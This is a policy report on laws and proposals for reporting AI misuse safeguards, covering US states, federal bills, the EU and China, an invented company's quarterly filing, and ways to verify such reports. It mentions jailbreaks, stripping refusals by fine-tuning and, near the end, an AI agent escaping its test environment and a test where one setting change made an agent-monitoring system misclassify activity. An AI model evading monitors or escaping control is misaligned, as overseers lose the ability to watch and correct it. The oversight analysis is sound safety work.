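Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws because it requires a large developer to have an independent third party audit its compliance every year. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but some obligations, including the audit, begin in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The enacted version, *Public Act 104-0538* (Illinois General Assembly), keeps California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

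Under the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but can't make payment depend on the result. It must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, though it may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive the redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who routinely sees the full documents.

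This audit tests whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether its safeguards are strong. If the developer commits in its framework to a red-team exercise before each release, the auditor can check that the exercise took place. If the exercise was weak but the framework set no standard for it, the auditor could still find substantial compliance. The audit does make it harder for a developer to claim safeguards it never installed.

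The engrossed bill also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, so that claims about models are easier to verify. A common format would help researchers compare companies, provided the companies report comparable results.

### Federal reporting and attempts to override the states

The United States had a federal reporting duty for almost fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Until official testing guidance existed, developers had to include the results of any red-team tests they had done on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. They also had to describe what they had done in response.

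This was closer to a report on misuse safeguards than anything the three states require, and it went to the government rather than the public. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report quarterly and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule.

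The Trump administration has since tried to stop states from filling the gap in federal law. In a December 2025 executive order, it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override such laws. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), the White House framework opposes letting states regulate AI development or penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. A federal ban on state regulation of AI development might override California's SB 53. The limit on penalties for third-party conduct probably would not, because SB 53 penalises a developer for its own failure to report, not for a customer's crime.

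In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that conflicting state laws may be invalid even if Congress hasn't expressly overridden them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. SB 53 therefore remained in force as of late November, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect in January. Congress could still change this. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. A November redraft of the leading House bill would let stricter state laws stand.

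Each state law lets officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, the federal rule must also require independent audits.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Its main safety duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, including with adversarial attacks, and reduce systemic risks. It must protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

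The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which the European Commission publishes in separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that 13 independent experts developed with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

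Under that chapter, a signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model. A signatory acting in good faith may send an interim version and finish the report within 15 business days. The report must justify the decision that the remaining risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and state the conditions under which the justification would fail. It includes test results with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so officials can see what the developer counted as a refusal. It must describe every safety mitigation, how each meets the Code's requirements, and where it falls short.

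The Code mainly requires mitigations to withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks or training intended to remove refusals, given how the developer releases the model. A developer that publishes weights therefore can't rely on a filter that exists only on its own website. The Code covers any significant lowering of the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or to large-scale cyberattacks. Unlike SB 53, it applies even when a hacker closely supervises the model.

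Signatories must update the report when they have reason to think their justification no longer holds. The Code gives near misses as an example of such a reason, so the graduate student's foiled plot could lead to an update under the Code, though it would go unreported in California. Even without such a reason, signatories generally have to provide an update at least every six months for their most capable models.

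A signatory's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. A single death is enough to require a report, whereas California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The signatory then sends further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that.

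The possible fines are much larger than the American ones. The Commission could fine a provider with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. It can impose fines for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, for ignoring a request for information or for answering one misleadingly. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission made its first requests for information that month. A request must state its purpose and legal basis, the information sought, the deadline, and the fines for a misleading answer. The Commission could use a request to obtain a company's catch rate or find out how long it takes to ban a dangerous user. OpenAI left both figures out of the Astra card.

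The public gets much less information than the AI Office. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive details. Outsiders therefore depend largely on the AI Office to notice unconvincing claims and press the company about them.

### China

China's binding duties come mainly from its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators have interpreted this to include public chatbots, which need approval before launch.

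A technical standard for these assessments contains the kind of numerical requirement that the American laws lack. Testers draw at least 300 questions from a bank of questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a similar sample of harmless questions. But the test categories mainly cover political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights, so a high score would be weak evidence that a model would keep refusing someone who repeatedly rephrases a request for help with a virus. Companies also don't have to publish their results.

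The Interim Measures also require a provider that discovers a customer using its service for illegal activities to take action (such as restricting or closing the account), keep records and report the matter to the authorities. This duty applies even if no one has been harmed, so it would cover the graduate student as soon as the company noticed him. SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the EU's AI Act have no equivalent. However, Chinese law also prohibits a great deal of political speech, so many of the people providers report may be dissidents rather than would-be terrorists.

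The AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, is guidance and doesn't create reporting duties. Version 2.0, from September 2025, already listed loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk. Ignoring this part of the guidance would not in itself break the law.

### Who falls outside

The thresholds exclude some capable models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), with about 37 billion of its parameters active at a time. At the commonly estimated six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American states'. The Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but the three states have no such procedure.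 California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027.

The revenue threshold excludes well-funded companies with low revenue. A start-up that had raised $10 billion, trained a frontier model and taken in $400 million in revenue last year would not have to publish a framework or any assessment of misuse in any of the three states. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, reported revenue of about 312 million yuan (about $43 million) for 2024. The main duties would not apply to it, even if it trained a model with far more than 10^26 operations, unless its revenue had risen more than tenfold or an affiliate's revenue counted.

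The RAISE Act covers foreign developers whose models are developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, and the EU's Act covers those that put a model on the EU market. But a state attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American office or assets. China's Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't protect people elsewhere from misuse of Chinese models. They don't cover a Boko Haram commander using DeepSeek in Nigeria, or anyone abroad who downloads the weights of GLM-5.2.

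Companies that host or modify someone else's model mostly have no reporting duties either. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use in training. A cloud company that downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals with a little extra training and sells access to it would therefore usually have no duties under the law, even if the original developer did. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. As a result, usually nobody has to report on the modified version that customers use.

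## Proposed designs for a safeguards report

Whether a developer has to report a loosened filter or a foiled plot depends on how lawmakers have designed the reporting scheme. They have to make seven choices:

1. who files a report
2. what triggers a filing
3. what the filing contains
4. who receives it
5. how much of it the public sees
6. how soon it is due
7. what happens if it is late or false

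A poor choice about one part of the report's design can undo a good choice about another. A long list of required contents achieves little if developers have to file only when they release a new model, because they can loosen a filter a week later without filing again. A heavy penalty for false statements won't deter a developer that is allowed to answer in generalities. Researchers have mostly worked on what a report should contain and who should receive it, while the federal proposals of 2026 give more attention to who files and when.

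### Reporting to governments and competitors

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers report to each other as well as to governments. They hope this will make risks better known, push developers towards safer practices and show governments what they are regulating. Any developer of frontier models could take part, including those that publish their models' weights.

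Only governments would receive details of development and deployment, such as training data and current training runs, because competitors could exploit them. Governments, participating developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks, harms and mitigations. For biology, the mitigations include keeping dangerous papers out of the training data, defences against jailbreaks, identity checks for users who want sensitive capabilities, and procedures for investigating people who break the rules. Developers would also report violations of their usage policies and near misses, such as the graduate student's foiled plot, which the state incident rules do not cover.

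Only developers that contribute information would receive any. This rule gives companies a reason to join and stops others from free-riding, but it probably won't attract a company that cares little about misuse. Under this rule alone, a developer that submitted three vague pages might get a detailed account of how its rivals monitor their users, so the scheme would also need a minimum standard for contributions and someone to enforce it.

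Developers may fear for their reputations, so Kolt and colleagues suggest removing company names from some of the information that other developers and experts see, though governments would still get the names. Readers will often be able to guess the company anyway, because there are few frontier developers and an unusual test or filter can identify its owner. In a voluntary scheme, each company could also pay a deposit and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith.

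They suggest that a compulsory scheme include legal safe harbours, which would protect companies from liability arising from their participation. Suppose a developer reports that its filter misses requests in one language, and an attacker later exploits the gap. Victims could cite the report as proof that the developer knew about it. A narrow safe harbour would keep the report out of evidence but let the victims prove the same facts from other records. This seems clearly better than a broad one, which might free the developer from liability for the weakness itself and so let it escape liability by reporting a problem instead of fixing it.

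Kolt and colleagues want the government recipients to be secure, technically competent, independent, and able to act on what they read. Different agencies might receive different parts of a report, with biosecurity specialists receiving the parts about biology. The proposal leaves the timing open. Developers might report a set number of days before release or when a model reaches a certain level of risk, though that level is harder to define.

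### A clearinghouse for dangerous findings

Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, a scheme proposed in June 2024, is loosely based on how security researchers report software flaws. A finder, who may be a developer or an outsider, discovers that a model can do something dangerous and tells a coordinator, preferably within the US government. The coordinator passes the important reports to defenders, mainly agencies responsible for a particular kind of risk, to give them as much time as possible before the capability becomes public. For example, if a developer found before release that its model was good at cyberattacks, the government and the company could use the same ability to protect critical infrastructure.

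The scheme covers capabilities, but lawmakers could easily adapt it to safeguards. At present, a university researcher who finds a jailbreak that defeats one company's biology filters may have nowhere to send it. Under an adapted scheme, she would send it to the coordinator, who would test it, inform the company and try it on other developers' models. The coordinator could also record how long each company took to fix the problem.

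An outsider can start this process, so it doesn't depend on a developer's willingness to report its own failures. But a clearinghouse covers only the weaknesses that somebody has found and passed on, so a regulator couldn't use it to find out what share of attacks a company catches.

The coordinator's workload depends on how clearly the rules define what to report. If the rules are vague, companies may report almost everything to avoid liability, making the important cases hard to find. They may also report too little if they fear that the legal protections don't cover a report. FAR.AI's 75 percent threshold for a universal jailbreak would be a reasonable starting point for deciding which jailbreaks to report.

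### STREAM and a counterpart for safeguards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) deals only with a report's contents. It is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability, in which a model answers a set of questions and testers score the answers. The criteria cover the threat a test concerns, how the test was built and graded, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, a comparison such as human experts' scores, and the developer's conclusions. STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test.

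*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found that 16 of the 23 criteria were met, in full or in part, by at least one report, but each report left out things that another included. No test in Google DeepMind's report met more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and none in Anthropic's met more than 11 of 23. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. None of the three reports gave an example question, fully described how the testers had prompted the model, or stated what result would prove its conclusions wrong.

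How a test is run can change what its result means. When OpenAI gave o3 a virology test that required choosing one correct answer per question, the model scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder format that required identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35. The easier format had probably hidden an improvement in a dangerous skill.

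STREAM doesn't cover red teaming, the main way to test safeguards. It does cover which safety mitigations were active during a test, since refusals can lower a capability score. A counterpart for safeguards could keep most of its structure. The developer would name the attackers and requests its safeguards should stop. It would state who wrote the test requests, how many there were, and whether people checked the automatic grader's decisions. It would also report the red teamers' hours, number of attempts and knowledge of the defences, and whether account bans interrupted them. In place of STREAM's results under alternative conditions, the developer would give results with individual safeguard layers switched off.

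Capability is naturally measured against a human expert, but a safeguard would have to be measured against the same attack on the same model without that safeguard. Suppose that 40 of 100 attacks get useful answers from the unprotected model, and four of those still work when the safeguard is on. The safeguard has stopped 90 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. If the developer reported only that 96 of 100 attacks failed, it would be taking credit for 60 that would have failed anyway.

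A safeguards report would also need some items that STREAM lacks. It should date each result, list changes to the safeguards since the last report, and include exceptions, such as customers with looser filters and products without account monitoring.

Secrecy is also a bigger problem for a safeguards report than for a capability report. Publishing a single example question from a capability test does little harm, but an attacker can use a working jailbreak at once. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. A safeguards report would rely on this arrangement much more than a capability report does.

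STREAM's most useful request may be that developers state in advance what would prove them wrong. A developer could write, for example, that it will consider its biology safeguards inadequate if they catch fewer than 80 percent of planted attacks in any quarter. This would make a bad result harder to explain away.

### The federal proposals of 2026

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a full bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. The November redraft of the leading House bill may already have made parts of the July text out of date. Any bill that has not passed lapses on 3 January 2027, when the Congress elected in November takes office.

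OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June, is a policy blueprint. OpenAI confirmed its authorship the next day in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is a plan by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. Neither the blueprint nor the plan includes bill text.

| Choice | FRONTIER Act, July text | OpenAI | ARI |
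|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; richer ones have extra duties | "Companies", with no threshold | Developers that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year |
| Trigger | A new or substantially modified model; an incident | An incident; no trigger stated for general reports | A model release; an incident; regular risk reports |
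| Contents on safeguards | Risk assessments and steps under the developer's framework; no item for safeguard tests | How companies implement safeguards and why the remaining risk is acceptable | How the developer tests for each risk, including red teaming, and when it must add mitigations |
| Recipient | The public and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The public; no office named for filings | The public and a federal regulator |
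| What the public sees | Reports with redactions | Reports with redactions | Frameworks, test results and risk reports |
| Deadline | By release; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | None stated | Test results by release; incidents "promptly" |
| Late or false filing | Up to $1 million per violation per day | "Enforceable consequences", not specified | Penalties, with no amounts given |

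The FRONTIER Act covers some companies that the state laws miss. A developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A well-funded start-up that the three states exempt from their main duties could easily qualify, and would then have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit.

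Smaller developers would also have to publish a report with each frontier model, but it could be nearly empty. The risk assessments it must include are those carried out under the developer's framework, and only large developers need a framework. A small developer might satisfy the law with a contact address, a release date, a list of languages and a few similar facts. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though cheaper training may give models below the thresholds dangerous capabilities.

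The bill also covers help with cyber weapons, whether or not a person supervises the model, so it would include the hacker whom California's definition leaves out. It keeps California's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage, and still leaves out help with ordinary explosives.

The bill's best provision on confidentiality requires developers that redact a public document to send the Under Secretary the full version, whereas California only requires them to keep it. But the July text lets developers redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could describe almost any misuse safeguard. Officials would still see the redacted material, but it might not include any safeguard tests, since the bill doesn't specifically ask for them. The Under Secretary could partly fix this by making regular tests a minimum requirement for frameworks, because developers must report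 the steps they take under their frameworks.

The bill creates a confidential channel for reports of catastrophic risk, but the only summary it requires every three months covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models. A company would have no duty to use the channel to report terrorists' use of its public chatbot. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) makes the routine reports sound broader than this. It says large developers must report catastrophic risk arising from their models, "including internal use". The bill's incident rules cover stolen weights, loss of control, certain kinds of deception by a model, and catastrophic harm that has already happened. A foiled attack or a newly discovered jailbreak would not normally qualify.

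The bill is more promising on changes after release. It requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, including when the developer makes significant changes to deployment that call for a new risk assessment. The Under Secretary would write the detailed criteria and could count loosening a biology filter as a substantial modification.

In its blueprint, OpenAI asks companies to describe their safeguards but leaves most of the seven choices to lawmakers. In a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) writes that lawmakers would have to specify the report's contents in detail, how often and where companies file it, and who settles disputes over redactions. She also recommends giving a regulator an unredacted copy, as the FRONTIER Act would. Without these rules, a company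 would write the report and decide for itself what to withhold.

Khan also expects problems with incident reporting. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report. The phrase "dangerous model behavior" in OpenAI's blueprint could cause a similar delay. She adds that a developer can't observe incidents once it has released a model's weights, so a duty to report them would in practice exempt open models.

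The blueprint's strongest proposal against misuse is a compulsory government evaluation of the most capable models' safeguards before release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, but could release the model regardless of the findings, or if the government missed its deadline.

Anthropic's draft bill would also require published reports, but Anthropic would give the government more power to act on them. Khan describes its June framework as a testing regime like aviation's, in which officials could block or reverse a release that failed. Under the draft bill, officials would have to ask a judge to do so. Bad reports would then have consequences, but developers would also have a much stronger motive to make their reports look good.

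ARI's plan covers a wider range of weapons, requiring developers to address explosives as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks and could never reduce the margin of safety. Each developer would name an officer responsible for its framework, so the regulator could ask a particular person why, for example, the framework had no test of requests about bombs.

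The most detailed filings in ARI's plan concern automated AI research and have little to do with terrorists. Developers would report confidentially each quarter on how far they have automated their own research, with figures such as the share of computing power that AI systems use for autonomous work. They would also report any material change within four business days. ARI borrows this timetable from American securities rules. It singles out automated research because faster research could make every other safety standard obsolete. The same timetable would suit misuse safeguards well. Developers could report test results every quarter and file a short notice within four business days of loosening an important filter.

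### A worked filing

Northmere is an invented company whose latest model can help with advanced biology. Every quarter it files a public report and a confidential supplement with a federal regulator. This is its filing for July to September.

| Line | Public report | Confidential supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat addressed | Novices and small trained groups seeking biological weapons | The pathogens, attack scenarios and test requests |
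| Safeguards and products covered | Refusals and filters on all products; account monitoring on 92 percent of conversations, because Northmere stores no data for some business customers | Filter settings; names of those customers |
| Attacks by testers | Eight outsiders spent 640 hours on 2,400 attempts, with all filters on and bans off; 31 attempts got a harmful answer; no universal jailbreak | The methods behind the 31 successes |
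| Planted attacks on the live service | Caught 344 of 400 (86 percent); blocked 0.2 percent of harmless biology conversations | Caught 190 of 200 attacks within one conversation, but 154 of 200 spread over several accounts |
| Trusted access | 310 organisations have looser biology filters; Northmere rejected 44 applicants and found one stolen account | Names of the organisations; what each may do; how the thief got in |
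| Known weaknesses | Found three; fixed two, after 4 and 11 days; one still open after 19 days | How each works, the products it affects and any temporary defence |
| Changes since last filing | Loosened the biology filter on 12 August; last quarter it caught 91 percent of planted attacks and blocked 0.7 percent of harmless conversations | The old and new filter settings |
| Signatory | Name and title of the head of safeguards | Staff who supplied each figure; location of the records |

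The public report contains what outsiders need to judge and compare the safeguards, while the supplement contains what would help an attacker choose a method or a target. A terrorist would gain little from learning that Northmere catches 86 percent of planted attacks, but more from learning that spreading an attack over several accounts raises his chance of escaping detection from 5 percent to 23 percent. Boko Haram's trained users already switched accounts when a tool refused them, so some attackers would guess this, but Northmere needn't confirm it. It could publish the breakdown once it had fixed this weakness.

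The regulator needs the breakdown by type of attack now. Suppose Northmere had promised to stop calling its safeguards adequate if they caught less than 80 percent of planted attacks. The overall figure would meet that threshold, but the figure for attacks spread over several accounts is 77 percent. With only 200 attempts, the true rate for those attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 82 percent. An official who saw both figures could ask for more tests and for a promise that covered each type of attack separately.

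Northmere publishes the number of trusted organisations because it shows how many customers have access that a thief might want, but a list of their names would help the thief choose targets. Northmere also publishes the number of unfixed weaknesses so that readers can see whether a backlog is growing. The method for exploiting the open weakness should go to other developers as well as to the regulator, since it may also work on those developers' models. Kolt and colleagues' reciprocal scheme or a clearinghouse could pass the method on without naming Northmere.

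The August change to the filter is public because it affected every customer. Northmere now blocks far fewer harmless biology conversations, but the filter also appears to miss more attacks. It caught 86 percent of planted attacks, down from 91, and if it were as good as before, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in forty. Given both results, readers can reasonably judge the change worthwhile or reckless, which they couldn't do if Northmere had reported only that biologists were complaining less. If ARI's timetable for automated research applied here, the regulator would have learned of the new filter within four business days instead of in October.

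The signatory's name is public so that they have a personal reason to check the figures before signing. The names of the staff who supplied the figures stay confidential, since a criminal might try to bribe or threaten people who know how the filters work.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Northmere could owe up to $30 million for filing a report 30 days late. A misleading report would be harder to punish. Suppose Northmere had published only the 95 percent catch rate for attacks within one conversation and let readers assume it applied to all attacks. The bill forbids developers from knowingly conveying a false impression, but only in the transparency report and only about subjects the report must cover. Catch rates are not among those subjects, so Northmere's lawyers could argue that the rule didn't apply. To counter that argument, a regulator would have to show that the tests were part of a risk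 assessment or another step under Northmere's framework.

Honest mistakes need different treatment. In November, Northmere might discover that its automatic grader had missed some successful attacks, and that the live service had caught only 320 of the 400. ARI's plan for filings on automated research would protect a developer that finds and corrects its own errors in good faith. If safeguards reports had the same protection, Northmere could correct the figure that week. Otherwise, it might wait for the next quarterly filing and attribute the lower number to an improved method.

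## How a report can be checked

Anyone with an account could test whether Northmere's filters block dangerous biology questions. An outsider would need the company's logs to check that it caught 86 percent of planted attacks, and would probably also need to talk to the staff who keep those logs. Developers are reluctant to give this access because it also exposes trade secrets and embarrassing failures.

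Five methods of verification, from least access to most, can support the five kinds of claim about a safeguard as follows.

| Method | It exists | It covers what the developer says | It resists attack | It works in daily operation | The remaining risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the public product | If users can notice it | For accounts the tester can open | Can disprove but not prove | No | No |
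| Reviewing documents | If the records are honest | On paper | Whether promised tests took place | No | Whether the argument has gaps |
| Government testing before release | In the version tested | In the version tested | Against the attacks tried | No | In part |
| Audit with staff and logs | Yes | Yes | By rechecking the developer's tests | For the period audited | Whether the evidence supports the estimate |
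| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes, including changes | By attacking the live system | While they stay | Whether the evidence supports the estimate |

None of these methods can fully confirm that the remaining risk is acceptable. An evaluator can discover that a developer has underestimated the harm, but the public and its government should decide how much harm to tolerate.

### Testing the public product

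Outside testing is better at exposing false claims than at confirming true ones. Finding one universal jailbreak disproves a claim that there are none, but a tester who finds nothing has shown only that the search is expensive, as FAR.AI's researchers did for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside testing also works on companies that publish nothing, since the tester needs only an ordinary account.

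Some safeguards are invisible to customers. If Northmere's filter blocks a request, the tester learns that the filter exists, but if the system refers the conversation to a human reviewer, she sees an ordinary answer. She could keep sending dangerous requests until Northmere banned her and note how long it took, but she couldn't use the result from one account to check Northmere's claim that it monitors 92 percent of conversations.

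A researcher who was banned for testing a developer's safeguards would be unable to continue her work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a proposal for safe harbours, under which developers promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test in good faith. This would make it easier to study refusals and filters. But researchers who are exempt from bans can't test them, so they would still need some accounts that the developer didn't recognise.

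### Comparing documents with the framework

In a compliance review, an independent reviewer checks whether a developer is following its own safety framework. In 2025, Aidan Homewood and others examined how such reviews could work. Suppose a developer's framework promises a red-team exercise with all filters on before each release. The reviewer would ask for the testers' contract, their instructions, the dated results and the record of the release decision, and check that the exercise finished before the decision.

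Charnock and colleagues point out that test transcripts can show that the developer used weak attacks or left out part of the system. Even though the test took place, this would undermine a claim that the system resists attacks. But the developer wrote these records and usually chooses which to hand over. Reviewing documents alone can't confirm that a filter stops attacks or that staff follow the written procedure when they are busy.

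Sharing documents also carries a legal risk. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered it to hand over a security consultant's report on what had gone wrong. A developer that fears a similar order may ask reviewers to put less in writing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators agree in advance to tell the developer about any legal demand they receive, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

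### Government testing before release

Government testers can work with information about weapons and attackers that a private reviewer shouldn't hold, and some get more access than customers do. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement, UK AISI began attacking the biological safeguards of OpenAI's Agent product and GPT-5 in May 2025, in weekly rounds and with non-public tools. Such access could let a tester see which layer stopped each request and find out whether a strong filter was hiding the model's weak refusals.

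Weekly rounds of testing help improve the safeguards, because the developer can repair a weakness and the testers can then attack the repair, but they make the final score harder to interpret. If the testers end with no successful attacks, the developer has fixed what they found, but a new team might still find other weaknesses.

Even an excellent test run before release can't confirm that monitoring works in daily operation, because the product has no public users yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that testing a whole system involves many more sources of variation than testing a model. Layered safeguards are such a system, and their test results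 can change with a filter setting or the type of account.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues more broadly in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model, so testing the final version shortly before release misses them. Apollo is mainly concerned with models that act against their developers. The objection has less force for misuse by customers, because they use only the released product, but it does apply to account monitoring and bans.

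### Audits with access to staff and logs

An audit gives outsiders access to staff and internal records for a limited period. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched an institute, AVERI, in January 2026 to develop such audits. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding framework defines four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits depend on deep access.

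With such access, an auditor could check Northmere's claim to have caught 344 of 400 planted attacks. She could pick 50 of the 344 catches at random and check in the logs whether the system flagged each one before anyone told the monitoring team it was a test. If all 50 were genuine, she could be 95 percent confident that no more than 18 of the 344 were false, and so that the true catch rate was at least 81 percent.

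This sample would not reveal attacks that Northmere had left out. If the company had planted 500 attacks and dropped 100 that got through, the true rate would be 69 percent, yet every catch in the sample would be genuine. To find the missing attacks, the auditor would need the original list of test accounts and should compare it with billing records or the testers' notes. Financial auditors have the same problem with debts left off a company's books.

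Interviews with staff can help reveal what a report omits, because staff know which tests the company ran. But Charnock and colleagues cite a finding by Homewood and colleagues that employees may withhold information from reviewers or alter it for psychological, organisational or legal reasons.

An audit also goes out of date. Northmere loosened its biology filter on 12 August, so an audit that ended in late July would have confirmed the catch rate of the earlier version only.

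### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with continuing access to its models, staff and records. Charnock and colleagues give the fullest account of how this should work. They focus on risks from a developer's internal use of AI, such as an agent escaping its test environment, but most of their design would also suit misuse safeguards. An evaluator at Northmere could insert her own attacks into live traffic, follow each alert through the queue, and see whether a reviewer acted in time or a filter discarded the alert first.

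Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. Evaluators would use the developer's internal systems, interview staff, attend relevant meetings and read records, comparing each source with the others. The developer would grant requests for further relevant information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would tell the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence to visits, because safeguards change between visits and the developer can prepare for a visit. Where that isn't feasible, they suggest periodic reviews, with extra reviews after serious incidents. They consider unannounced visits useful but expensive to arrange.

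To remain independent, evaluators would control their own reports, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid large commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on their findings. Organisations could rotate their staff, since people who share an office for a year may become reluctant to criticise each other. A waiting period before an evaluator joins the developer or a competitor would reduce both the risk of leaks and the temptation to please a future employer.

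To protect confidential information, evaluators would use company laptops, sign non-disclosure agreements and take no copies away, and the developer would log their activity. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. In a report on misuse safeguards, the removable information would have to include working jailbreaks, which Northmere covers in its confidential supplement.

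Problems would first be reported to a named senior employee responsible for safety, who would have to oversee the company's response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues would later add a route to government for cases where the board fails to act, but they expect this to be difficult while participation is voluntary, since it could deter developers from taking part.

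Early trials suggest that the access is useful. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the software misclassify an agent's activity, so that the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another bug within 24 hours of hearing about it.

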